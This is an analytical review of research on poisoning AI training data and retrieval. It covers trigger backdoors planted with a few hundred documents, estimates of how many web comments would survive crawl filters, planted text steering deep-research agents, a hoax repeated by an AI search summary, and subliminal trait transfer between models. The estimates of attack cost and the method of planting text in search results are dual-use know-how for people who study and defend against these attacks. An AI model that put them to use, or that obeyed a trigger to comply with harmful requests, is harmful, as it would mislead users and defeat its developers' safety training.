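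The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained the larger models on more text, up to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. Each document opened with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

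The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when the tokens in a text are less predictable. If the average token has a probability of 1%, perplexity is about 100. They consider a rise of 50 noticeable damage. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

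Two further experiments gave similar results. Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and how reliably it did so again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples it had seen. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned during fine-tuning to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

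Hillel and colleagues' explanation for planted votes also fits here. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo the backdoor. But other people write constantly about well-known companies, politicians and medicines, and training on that text could counteract the planted content. Changing a model's opinion of these subjects may therefore take far more than 250 documents.

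Making a model produce gibberish after a secret phrase doesn't let an attacker decide what it tells ordinary users. Souly and colleagues also placed the documents directly in the training data, so their experiment doesn't show that anyone could get 250 documents past a crawler and filters. Their largest model is small by current standards. They did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training, although further training on clean text slowly weakened the one that switched Pythia to German.

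### From a comment to a training set

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment on an ordinary web page would end up in a training set. The researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and processed them much as the developers of the open dataset Dolma 3 do.

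| Step | Share that passes | Pages left from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment is still there after software extracts the page's text | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% | about 1,340 |

Multiplying the three shares gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

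Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker could skip them. If we count only the pages with comments, the estimate is 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 comments. Automated accounts could write that many, but getting them published would be harder than the estimate assumes.

Graf and colleagues planted comments in saved copies of web pages, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites and their users. The planted comments replaced existing ones and were short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The researchers also posted test comments on private copies of WordPress, the most common platform in their sample, to confirm that a crawler would pick them up. Neither step exposed the comments to a working site's spam filters and moderators. The 3.4% also counts every page on which the researchers detected a comment system, but their breakdown by platform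 shows that only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker who could use only those pages would have to try more than 800,000 random pages to get 250 surviving comments.

The estimate is also based on pages that Common Crawl had already visited. An attacker doesn't know which pages the next crawl will visit, or whether a moderator will remove the planted content first.

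The comments are also much shorter than the documents in the backdoor experiment. Those 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in total. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens, so an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to supply the same amount of text. At the estimated survival rate, the attacker would have to try more than six million pages. Which calculation is right depends on whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more, and Souly and colleagues did not vary the two separately.

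Most planted comments that failed were removed because of the rest of the page. The filters keep or discard whole pages, and they kept only 7.2% of pages with natural comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones. One filter discards pages that aren't in English, and others check for repetition or poor writing. An attacker therefore gains little from polishing the comment. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, the survival rate did not increase significantly.

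The paper compares its 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents, and concludes that comments could affect more data than all of Wikipedia. That would happen only if an attacker commented on every suitable page in the crawl. The two figures also measure different things, since the 0.13% is a share of the pages that enter the process and the 0.067% is a share of the documents that come out.

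The same method showed that online advertisements are a poor way to plant text. Like comments, they let outsiders put content on other people's pages. But most are loaded by scripts in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. Among more than a million advertising slots, the researchers found no text advertisements, and 92.9% were empty placeholders. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually with a separate frame whose text the crawler couldn't read as part of the page. The little text that did appear came from the advertising system, not from advertisers.

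### What later training leaves behind

To test whether planted comments would affect a model, Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3. They added short passages to the text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna. They then tested how often each model gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. A model with no preference would do so about 50% of the time. Finally, they fine-tuned every model on ordinary chat and safety examples and repeated the test.

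The figures below are percentage points above a clean model of the same size.

| Model size | 0.001% of tokens planted: before fine-tuning | After | 0.1% of tokens planted: before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the planted text had a clear effect at every model size. At the 0.001% rate, the effect was stronger in larger models, probably because they were also trained on more planted text. The 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 26,000 planted tokens, and the largest on 520,000, or some 10,000 comments.

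Fine-tuning removed much more of the effect from the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and about 14% in the largest. The passages in these tests were laid out as conversations between a user and an assistant, so a developer could easily filter them out. With the speaker labels removed, the passages looked more like ordinary comments, and the largest model ended up 0.3 points below the clean one.

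Zhang, Rando and colleagues found more persistent effects in an earlier experiment. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then put the models through fine-tuning and preference tuning with DPO. Three of the four attacks they tested still had measurable effects afterwards. One used a trigger to make the models write gibberish, another used a trigger to make them repeat private instructions, and the third, which needed no trigger, made them favour chosen products or false facts. Ordinary safety training removed the fourth, a trigger for obeying harmful requests.

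The gibberish attack also persisted when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, but the researchers did not test the other attacks below 0.1%. At 0.1%, the attacker supplied 100 million tokens, equal to about two million short comments. At the survival rates Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would have to post about 50 million comments to get that many into the data.

The two studies therefore disagree about whether a planted preference fades as models grow. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and the effect of this attack, even though their models received more safety training. They also used more poisoned text and covered 100 comparisons instead of three, and either difference could matter. Both studies used models far smaller than today's, so neither shows what would happen in a large commercial model. The evidence is strongest for attacks in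 which a rare trigger produces a simple effect, and much weaker for changing what a model tells everyone, which is what most propagandists would want.

### Platform feeds and small training sets

When a developer licenses posts directly from a platform, the posts arrive as separate records rather than as part of a crawled web page. The developer doesn't have to find the comment section on a page, and no surrounding text can cause a filter to reject the posts. But the attacker has to get past the platform's moderation and the developer's rules for choosing posts. The 0.13% figure doesn't measure the effect of either.

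The number of planted posts that reach the training data could depend heavily on how the developer selects posts. Suppose an attacker publishes 1,000 posts and moderators leave 500 online. If the developer keeps half of those, 250 planted posts enter the training data. If the developer instead takes a random sample of one post in a thousand, the 500 will probably contribute one or none. Choosing posts by popularity would exclude most posts from unknown accounts, although an attacker with many accounts could use them to like the planted posts.

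The size of the training set matters too. If each planted post has 50 tokens, 250 of them make up 0.000005% of a pretraining set of 260 billion tokens, but 0.125% of a fine-tuning set of 10 million. Souly and colleagues found that this share hardly affects whether a backdoor works. It may well affect whether a planted opinion influences the model, because a small set might contain no other posts on the subject to contradict it. Developers also often train on a small set several times, which repeats the planted posts.

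Attackers also have an advantage when a company adds posts to a finished assistant, because the clean fine-tuning that removed much of the effect in the experiments above may not follow. However, reading a sample by hand covers more of a small dataset than of one with 260 billion tokens. Developers should add harmless marked posts to their own feed and count how many reach the final training set, to estimate how many of an attacker's posts would.

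### Planting text for AI search

An attacker can avoid all these obstacles by targeting retrieval. A system that searches the web can repeat a planted comment as soon as the search engine indexes it, without any change to the model's weights.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, Cornell Tech, 2026) tests whether planted content can influence deep-research agents, which divide a question into many web searches and write a report with sources. An attacker can't predict the exact searches, but when the researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, related questions often led to the same few Reddit threads, YouTube pages and other pages that the public can write on. Adding text to one of those pages could affect answers to a group of questions.

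Researchers attacked three open systems, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, all using GPT-4o-mini to write. For each topic, they invented something to promote. In one example, they added a 12-word recommendation for a non-existent Mexican restaurant to the search result for a Reddit thread about food in Austin. Co-STORM's report then recommended the restaurant alongside real ones and cited the thread. The researchers' software added the text to search results before they reached the agent, and only when the search had returned the chosen page, so nothing was posted on Reddit.

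The results below are for about 13 planted words on a single page per topic.

| System | Runs that retrieved the planted text | Reports naming the invented product or place, when retrieved | Same, out of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The 38–51% range in the paper's summary covers only the reports for which the search returned the planted text. Across all reports, the range was 22–37%, which is still high given that the planted text was one sentence on one page.

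OmniThink resisted the planted text best because it selects the passages most similar to the part of the report it is writing, which excluded some of that text. Co-STORM added every search snippet to its notes. Even when the researchers put about 130 planted words at the end of full Reddit threads, targeting three pages per topic, 18–31% of all reports named the invented product or place.

The attack's success depended as much on the topic as on the system. When the systems retrieved the planted text, they named an invented alternative to a roadside-assistance company in 45–100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in only 0–30%. Searches about supplements for building muscle or losing weight rarely returned the same public page twice, so the planted text almost never reached the agent on those topics.

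After an early version of the study attracted publicity, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through their threads. The researchers then tested 460 questions adapted from such communities, with planted text promoting a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM mentioned the compound in 10% of its reports. Readers may have little besides the report to tell them whether an obscure compound exists, whereas they can check a restaurant by looking for its address.

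Whether the attack works on commercial products is unknown, because testing it would have meant putting false text on the live web. The study could only count how often two products cited pages that the public can write on. These pages made up 12.1% of the sources cited by Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those cited by OpenAI's system. The first figure suggests that Gemini could often encounter planted text, but doesn't show whether it would rely on it. OpenAI's system may use such pages without citing them, so its low figure doesn't prove that it is safe. The study also did not test how long real moderators would leave the text online, or whether a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini would reject it.

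The most obvious defence is to block public forums. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov warn that this makes reports worse, but in their own measurements a judge model's average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that such scores don't capture the value of first-hand experience, which is plausible, since someone who has tried to cancel a contract may know things that the company's website leaves out. Filtering out unnatural text did not work, because the planted passages were more fluent than normal forum posts. Comparing the finished report with a clean one did not help either, because the two were mostly the same.

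### A false death on Reddit

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit community whose members publish absurd claims and pretend to believe one another. One post claimed that Vice President JD Vance had bitten Trump after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised that the bite would give him superpowers. The community has attracted 46,000 followers since January, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* treats the error as a sign of a wider problem with AI search.

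The details fit retrieval better than training, although AdNews writes that DuckDuckGo's language model "absorbed" the story, which sounds like training. The Russian-language outlet RTVI reports in *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа* that the summary linked to an article by WKNA News, a fake local news site that produces its text with AI and uses screenshots from r/poisonai. The summary also cited a genuine ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, which didn't mention Trump or Vance. The false answer appeared about 20 days after the invented date of death, which leaves little time for the story to enter a new model's training data. DuckDuckGo also relies on models from several other companies, so a change in its summaries would not mean that any of those companies had trained on the posts.

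The episode therefore doesn't show that a model's weights changed, and the Cornell experiment didn't change any. The simplest check would be to ask the underlying model the same question with search turned off. If it no longer repeated the claim, the claim came from the search results.

A DuckDuckGo representative admitted on Reddit that the company had been fooled and promised to improve the summaries, RTVI reports. Reddit took no action against the community. A spokesperson told AdNews that it was "clearly satire" and so would not generally count as misleading under Reddit's policy. That is reasonable for people who visit the community and see one joke after another, but software can easily misread a joke that has been copied elsewhere. The fake news site repeated the story without its context, and the search summary then presented it as fact.

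### Planted propaganda or missing coverage

When a chatbot repeats a false political story, it can be hard to tell whether someone was trying to influence the chatbot. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, claims that the pro-Kremlin Pravda network publishes false stories in bulk to get them into chatbots' answers. Other research attributes such answers to data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. A search for an obscure rumour may return only the sites that spread it, even if their owners weren't trying to influence chatbots.

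Both explanations can be true of the same answer. A propagandist may choose subjects that nobody else covers, and a network that publishes widely will fill many gaps by accident. But they predict different things. If gaps in coverage are the main cause, false answers should mostly concern obscure subjects and become less common once reliable outlets write about those subjects. If the network has changed the models themselves, they should also repeat some of its claims with search turned off, and on subjects that other outlets cover well.

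The Cornell results show that an attacker doesn't always need a gap in the available information, since the invented restaurant appeared alongside many real ones in a report on a subject with plenty of other sources. But recommending one more restaurant doesn't contradict anything the agent has read, whereas a false claim about a widely reported event usually does. Publishing accurate information should therefore help more against false news than against false product recommendations.

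### Poisoning as protest

Some people defend poisoning as a protest against companies that train on public writing without asking, because opting out affects only future training. If copied text might contain deliberate errors, developers would have a reason to ask permission, pay for reliable material or respect a refusal. A prank can also expose a weakness that a company has ignored, as the rabies story did with DuckDuckGo.

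Zhang, Rando and colleagues describe a use that is closer to defending one's own property. If a model had already learned to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, publishers could put that phrase on their pages to stop the model from producing a useful answer from their work. This would affect only answers that use those pages. But someone would first have to plant the backdoor in a widely used model, and anyone else who learned the phrase could put it on other pages.

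The main objection is that false text harms bystanders, since the people who read a wrong answer usually had no part in deciding how the company trained its model. Few readers would believe that a politician died after a bite from his deputy, but the same method can produce a plausible false claim about a medicine. A protester's good motive doesn't make that claim safer. Robbie Ford of Monash University told AdNews that these groups' work is functionally similar to brands' attempts to influence AI answers.

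Planted content also harms some developers more than others. DuckDuckGo presents itself as an alternative for people who want to avoid AI, yet it was the company that the rabies story embarrassed. Graf and colleagues point out that developers who publish their datasets and filters give attackers more information to use, and that smaller languages are more vulnerable because less text exists in them. Moderators, many of them volunteers, have to remove whatever protesters and advertisers post. Ford doubts that any of this will stop the large companies from using Reddit, because its human writing remains valuable to them even if some of it is poisoned.

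The experiments also make it doubtful that the protest affects the models it targets. Comments written in ordinary language had almost no effect on the largest model Graf and colleagues fine-tuned, while text placed where an AI search tool would read it affected the tool's answers immediately. A protester who posts false claims to damage a company's next model may therefore do little to that model but mislead people who use AI search today. Blocking crawlers or refusing to post on a platform that sells its data puts pressure on the companies without that risk, but a company would notice only if many people acted together.

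## Training on what other agents write

Some developers train their agents on text that other agents wrote. They may do this on purpose or without knowing that it is happening.

The deliberate method is imitation, or distillation, in which a developer has a strong model (the teacher) answer thousands of requests, then fine-tunes another model (the student) on the answers. The student can also learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible answer, which contain more information than a single answer. But as Zhao and Zhong (2026) note in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, this requires access to the teacher's raw outputs, not just its text.

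Agents' logs are a less obvious source of agent-written training data. A company that runs agents can record their requests, tool calls, results and messages to one another, then fine-tune the next version on the records of tasks that went well. If the agents worked with other companies' agents, the logs contain those agents' text too. The company may then be training its agents to imitate another developer's model without having decided to.

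Agents also publish text that crawlers copy. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Moltbook Files* that such text is often unlabelled, and that developers who collect web data routinely include social media without checking who or what wrote the posts.

### A forum for agents

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Owners registered more than 150,000 agents within three days of its opening, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). The agents debated their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity, and screenshots of these posts spread around the world.

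People were behind much of this activity. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found Moltbook's database unprotected and learned from it that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. The news site 404 Media found that the same weakness let people post as any agent.

Li also used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, whereas its owner can tell it to post at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% with a ratio above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest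 as unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The timing method gives suggestive but indirect evidence. A 44-hour shutdown allowed a partial check, because every owner had to log their agents in again afterwards. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing. Owners who follow the site closely would return first, but that doesn't show that they wrote the posts. Agents with irregular timing were also no more likely than regular ones to post advertising or other text that suggested a human instruction. Li takes this to mean that timing and content reveal different kinds of influence, but it could also mean that timing is a poor sign of influence.

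Regular timing doesn't rule out human direction either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes owners writing configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, which the agent then follows without further prompting. It also reports that people got around the site's check for agents to run spam campaigns and plant instructions for other agents.

Developers therefore can't rely on the number of accounts on such a forum to estimate how many independent sources it has. Before the platform intervened, four accounts had written 32% of all the comments Li collected. An attacker who needs a few hundred planted documents, as in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, could write them all through agents that appear unrelated.

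### Training on Moltbook posts

Brach and colleagues collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook's first 12 days. To test how the posts would change a model, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the posts' titles and text. They used LoRA adapters at three strengths, from rank 64 with one pass through the data to rank 256 with three passes. They repeated all three runs on the same number of Reddit posts.

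TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test on subjects many people hold false beliefs about, scored by the percentage of correct choices. To measure alignment, a judge model gave each answer to Betley and colleagues' questions a score out of 100. The margins are 95% intervals across individual answers.

| Training data | Strength | TruthfulQA | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.6 | 93.1 ± 3.7 |
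| Moltbook | Low | 23.1 | 90.6 ± 3.9 |
| Moltbook | Medium | 21.2 | 80.0 ± 15.3 |
| Moltbook | High | 18.7 | 92.5 ± 6.6 |
| Reddit | Low | 20.9 | 92.5 ± 4.1 |
| Reddit | Medium | 21.3 | 75.0 ± 16.8 |
| Reddit | High | 21.4 | 86.9 ± 2.6 |

Fine-tuning on agents' posts from Moltbook halved the model's truthfulness score, but most of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning a finished assistant on forum posts, whoever wrote them. Reddit posts lowered the score almost as much at the highest strength, and slightly more at the lowest. Models trained on Moltbook scored at most 2.7 points below those trained on Reddit, or about 22 of the test's 817 questions. Brach and colleagues report only one score per setting, so this gap could be due to chance.

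The alignment scores are even less clear. Brach and colleagues describe a consistent decline on Moltbook data, to between 70 and 80, but in their results only the medium setting falls that far, and its margin of error includes the original model's score. At the highest strength, the Moltbook model scored almost the same as the original. Training on Reddit data produced both the lowest average and the clearest decline, from 93.1 to 86.9. These results are not evidence that agents' posts are worse for alignment than people's.

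The control matches the number of posts but not their length, so one model may have trained on much more text than the other. The Reddit posts come from a collection published in 2025, and some may be machine-written. A third set of runs on ordinary web pages, like the set in Xing and colleagues' brain-rot experiment, would show how much of the damage comes from fine-tuning on any raw text. The runs at the highest strength also used half the peak learning rate of the others, which may be why the results don't worsen steadily as strength increases.

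Brach and colleagues conclude that developers should treat agent forums as about as risky, on average, as other unfiltered social media. But the posts contained a danger that neither test measures.

### Passwords and keys in the posts

Before releasing the dataset, the researchers used software to find and mask private information. It masked 13,373 items. More than half were cryptocurrency addresses, which people often publish so that others can pay them. But it also masked 140 strings that looked like passwords, 48 API keys (which let a program use an online service on the owner's account) and seven seed phrases (lists of words that give control of a cryptocurrency wallet).

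These counts are rough because the software treated whatever followed the word "password" as a password and recognised only OpenAI-style API keys, so it probably flagged some harmless text and missed other keys. Thieves could have copied any of these items from the public site without training a model. Training adds the risk that a model will repeat a key long after the owner has deleted the post. Masking the items in one dataset doesn't remove them from at least two other Moltbook collections, which contain the original posts. An owner whose agent has leaked a key should therefore cancel the key rather than rely on deleting the post.

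### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Leaked keys and bad advice are visible in the text, but a student model can also acquire a trait that appears nowhere in its training data. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

"Subliminal Learning" (Cloud et al., 2025) describes a main experiment in which researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same original model without the instruction about the animal, on the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the teacher's more often than it had before the fine-tuning. A misaligned teacher can pass on its misalignment in the same way, and code and written reasoning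 can also carry traits.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses a smaller example that makes the cause easier to see. Its network recognises handwritten digits and has one output for each of the ten digits, plus several extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns from labelled pictures of digits. Nobody trains its extra outputs, but they change because they share many weights with the digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and is trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on pictures of random noise. It can then recognise digits far better than chance, although it has never trained on a digit or a label.

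### Why the starting weights matter

Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start, and suppose that training has changed the teacher's weights to θ₀ + d, where d is small. Write f(θ) for the list of all the outputs that the student has to copy. J is the Jacobian of f at θ₀, a table with one row for each output and one column for each weight. Each entry gives how fast that output rises as that weight increases. Multiplying J by d therefore gives the approximate change in the teacher's outputs:

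f(θ₀ + d) − f(θ₀) ≈ Jd.

The student starts at θ₀, and its loss is half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. The gradient of this loss is about −JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. A training step moves against the gradient, so with learning rate η it changes the student's weights by

Δ ≈ ηJᵀJd.

The inner product of this step with the teacher's own change is

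d · Δ ≈ η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖².

The last term, ‖Jd‖², is the squared length of Jd, so it can't be negative. For small enough changes, the student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the training data is about. The inner product is zero only if d has no effect on the outputs the student copies.

Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have two weights, a and b, which all start at 0. Weight a sets the strength of a model's preference for owls, and the student is trained only to copy the teacher's output, a + b. The teacher's a rises to 0.1, and so does its output. With a learning rate of 0.5, one training step raises both of the student's weights by 0.05. The student's output now matches the teacher's, and the student has gained half of the teacher's preference for owls. The other half of the step went into b, which did not change in the teacher.

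Suppose the student's b had started at 0.3 instead of 0. The student's output would have been too high, so the same step would have lowered both weights by 0.1 and reduced its fondness for owls. When the starting weights differ, training also corrects for differences unrelated to the trait, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### What the derivation leaves open

Moving towards the teacher's weights can weaken the teacher's trait. If g is the gradient of the trait, one step changes the trait by about g · Δ = η(Jg) · (Jd), which can be negative. It can't be negative if the teacher's change was a small step along g, because d is then a positive multiple of g and the product is a positive multiple of the squared length of Jg. Li, Ying and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the digit network, assuming the teacher and the student each take a single step.

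Real training takes many steps, and Kitkana and Arora (2026) point out in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that the theory doesn't guarantee that later steps still favour the trait. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) increased the teacher's learning rate in the digit experiment. The student first improved with the teacher, then got worse once the teacher's weights had moved too far from their starting values.

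Zhang and Chen also tested whether a student learns as much from ordinary outputs as from the extra ones. They trained networks on digits and pictures of clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the same network as it was before that change, and copied only the teacher's answers about digits. In a very small conventional network, the student made the clothing error about 41% as often as the teacher. In the type of network developers commonly use for images, it hardly made the error at all. The quantum networks of the paper's title passed on nearly all of it. So besides sharing a start with the teacher, the student must copy outputs that reflect the change that produced the trait.

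### The trait as a steering vector

The experiments with numbers don't fit the derivation exactly. In most of them, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instruction, so d is zero. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers this case. They argue that the instruction acts much like a steering vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns weights that add a similar vector.

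They measured both vectors. If h is the internal activity and x is a request for numbers, then

v_teacher = average of [h(original model, trait instruction, x) − h(original model, neutral instruction, x)]

v_student = average of [h(student, neutral instruction, x) − h(original model, neutral instruction, x)].

During training, the student's vector became closely aligned with the teacher's. This did not happen in a control student trained on numbers written under a neutral instruction. The researchers then tested whether the vectors cause the effect. When they added v_teacher to the teacher's activity and left out the instruction, its numbers still passed on the trait. When they kept the instruction but removed the vector, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Cancelling v_student after training removed more than half of the trait, so the vector explains most of the effect but not all.

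This account also helps predict which traits will pass to a student. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added the animal's vector directly to a model and checked whether the model began to name that animal. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students trained on numbers did not acquire those preferences either.

This explanation also suggests why the effect shouldn't pass between unrelated models. A vector that means "owl" in one model slightly changes which numbers that model writes, but the changes depend on how that model is arranged internally. Blank and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with ten traits. Adding a model's own vector for a trait reliably helped it predict text that the same model had written with that trait. But OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers and had no effect on its predictions of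 Qwen's ordinary text. With two versions of OLMo 3, one of them trained for longer reasoning, each version's vectors did help it predict the other's text. The researchers didn't train OLMo on Qwen's text or the reverse, so the test supports the explanation without directly showing that transfer fails.

### How easily the effect disappears

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. In Qwen, a preference for cats passed most strongly with rank-8 adapters and a preference for eagles with rank 64. The effect weakened at higher ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo. The small digit networks pass on their skill even when all their weights are trainable, so the dependence on LoRA may be specific to language models.

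The effect also depends on the student's instructions during the test. The original Qwen named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. The rank-32 student was trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher under Qwen's standard opening instruction. It then named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the same instruction, but in only 12.9% with no instruction. A tester who left out the instruction would have missed most of the change. Dubiński and colleagues similarly found misalignment only in settings that resembled the training data.

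This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to attack a model, but it is still relevant to customised agents because LoRA is the usual way to customise a model cheaply, and a company generally runs its agents under the same standing instructions for months. Some of the strongest results come from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

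### When the student learns a related trait

The extra change in b in the example above suggests that a student might also learn something its teacher didn't have. Zhao and Zhong studied this with 30 colours, 30 animals and 30 cities. They instructed a teacher to prefer one of them, trained a student on unrelated text such as numbers, Python code or maths solutions, and measured how much the probability of every possible answer had changed. If p₀ is the probability before training and p_z the probability after learning from a teacher that prefers z, the transfer to answer z′ is

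SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [p_z(z′) / p₀(z′)].

Training on the output of a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of green more than that of emerald. When the teacher preferred vermilion, the log-probability of red rose by 10.89 and that of vermilion by only 0.16. In all 30 combinations of model, subject and training method, transfer was stronger between similar traits, such as two shades of red, than between dissimilar ones.

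In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. But each trait had 29 competitors, so if the gains had been random, the teacher's trait would have come first in only about 3% of cases. It came first in about 25%, which suggests that the student does learn something specific, but not very precisely.

A developer who knows that a teacher has a particular fault should therefore test the student for similar faults as well as that one. Zhao and Zhong studied only harmless preferences, so it is still unclear whether harmful traits spread to related traits in the same way. Their teachers and students always started from the same model.

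### Mixed forums and agents built on one model

Agents on a forum like Moltbook run on many different models. If the shared-start condition holds, a student can pick up hidden traits only from agents that run on the same model as the student or a close relative. It can still learn whatever other agents openly express, such as insecure code or contempt for people, because ordinary imitation doesn't need a shared start. We can't learn much about hidden traits from the Moltbook experiment, because Brach and colleagues do not separate posts by agents running on Qwen from the rest.

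Even agents built on the same model may partly cancel one another out. Suppose n agents write equal amounts of text in reply to similar requests, and their weights differ from the student's starting weights by d₁, d₂, …, dₙ. The formula above is linear in d, so one step on all their text together moves the student by

Δ ≈ ηJᵀJd̄,

where d̄ is the average of the n changes. If the changes are equally large and unrelated, d̄ is shorter than each of them by a factor of about √n. A hundred agents with a hundred different quirks would leave a tenth of one agent's change. But a change they all share stays the same size however many agents there are.

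If a company runs thousands of agents on one model and fine-tunes that model on their logs, every log comes from the same starting weights. Training on a fair sample of text from an agent with no changes and no special instructions leaves the model the same on average, because the model is imitating its own text. But a faulty adapter that all the agents use, or a standing instruction that they all receive, would affect every log in a similar way.

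The steering-vector results suggest that an instruction may keep affecting agents after it is removed. Suppose a company tells all its agents to be more agreeable, removes the instruction after complaints, and then trains the next version on logs from the weeks when the instruction was in use. The new version could learn some of the agreeableness from the text, even if a filter had removed every openly flattering reply. No published experiment has tested this with real logs. A company could do so by training one copy of the model on logs from before it added the instruction and another on logs from when the instruction was in use, then comparing how agreeable they are.

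### Training again and again on generated text

Moltbook's posts could also enter the training data of models whose agents then write more posts. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models get worse when each generation trains on text written by the one before, and called this model collapse. Rare content disappears first. If one document in 1,000 mentions a fact, a random sample of 1,000 documents leaves it out 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample without the fact can't learn it, and neither can any later model trained only on that model's output.

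This happens when each new set of generated text replaces the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that the damage stays limited if developers keep the original human data and add the generated text to it, because every generation of the model can still learn from the rare documents. A developer who adapts an agent to a continuing feed therefore needs to keep text that people are known to have written. It is easier to be sure of this for text from before chatbots became common than for recent posts.

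## Memory, profiles and skills that change an agent without retraining

People can change an agent's behaviour without changing its weights by editing its saved notes, user profiles, instructions or skills. Many agents also edit these themselves.

### The memory cycle

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Princeton University, describes a simple version of the cycle. Suppose Kate asks a household robot for her favourite drink. The agent turns her request and a description of the room into a list of numbers (an embedding) and retrieves the saved notes whose embeddings are most similar. A language model picks out what is relevant and adds it to the text the agent reads before acting. If the request is ambiguous and no note helps, the agent asks Kate what she prefers and saves her answer before fetching anything.

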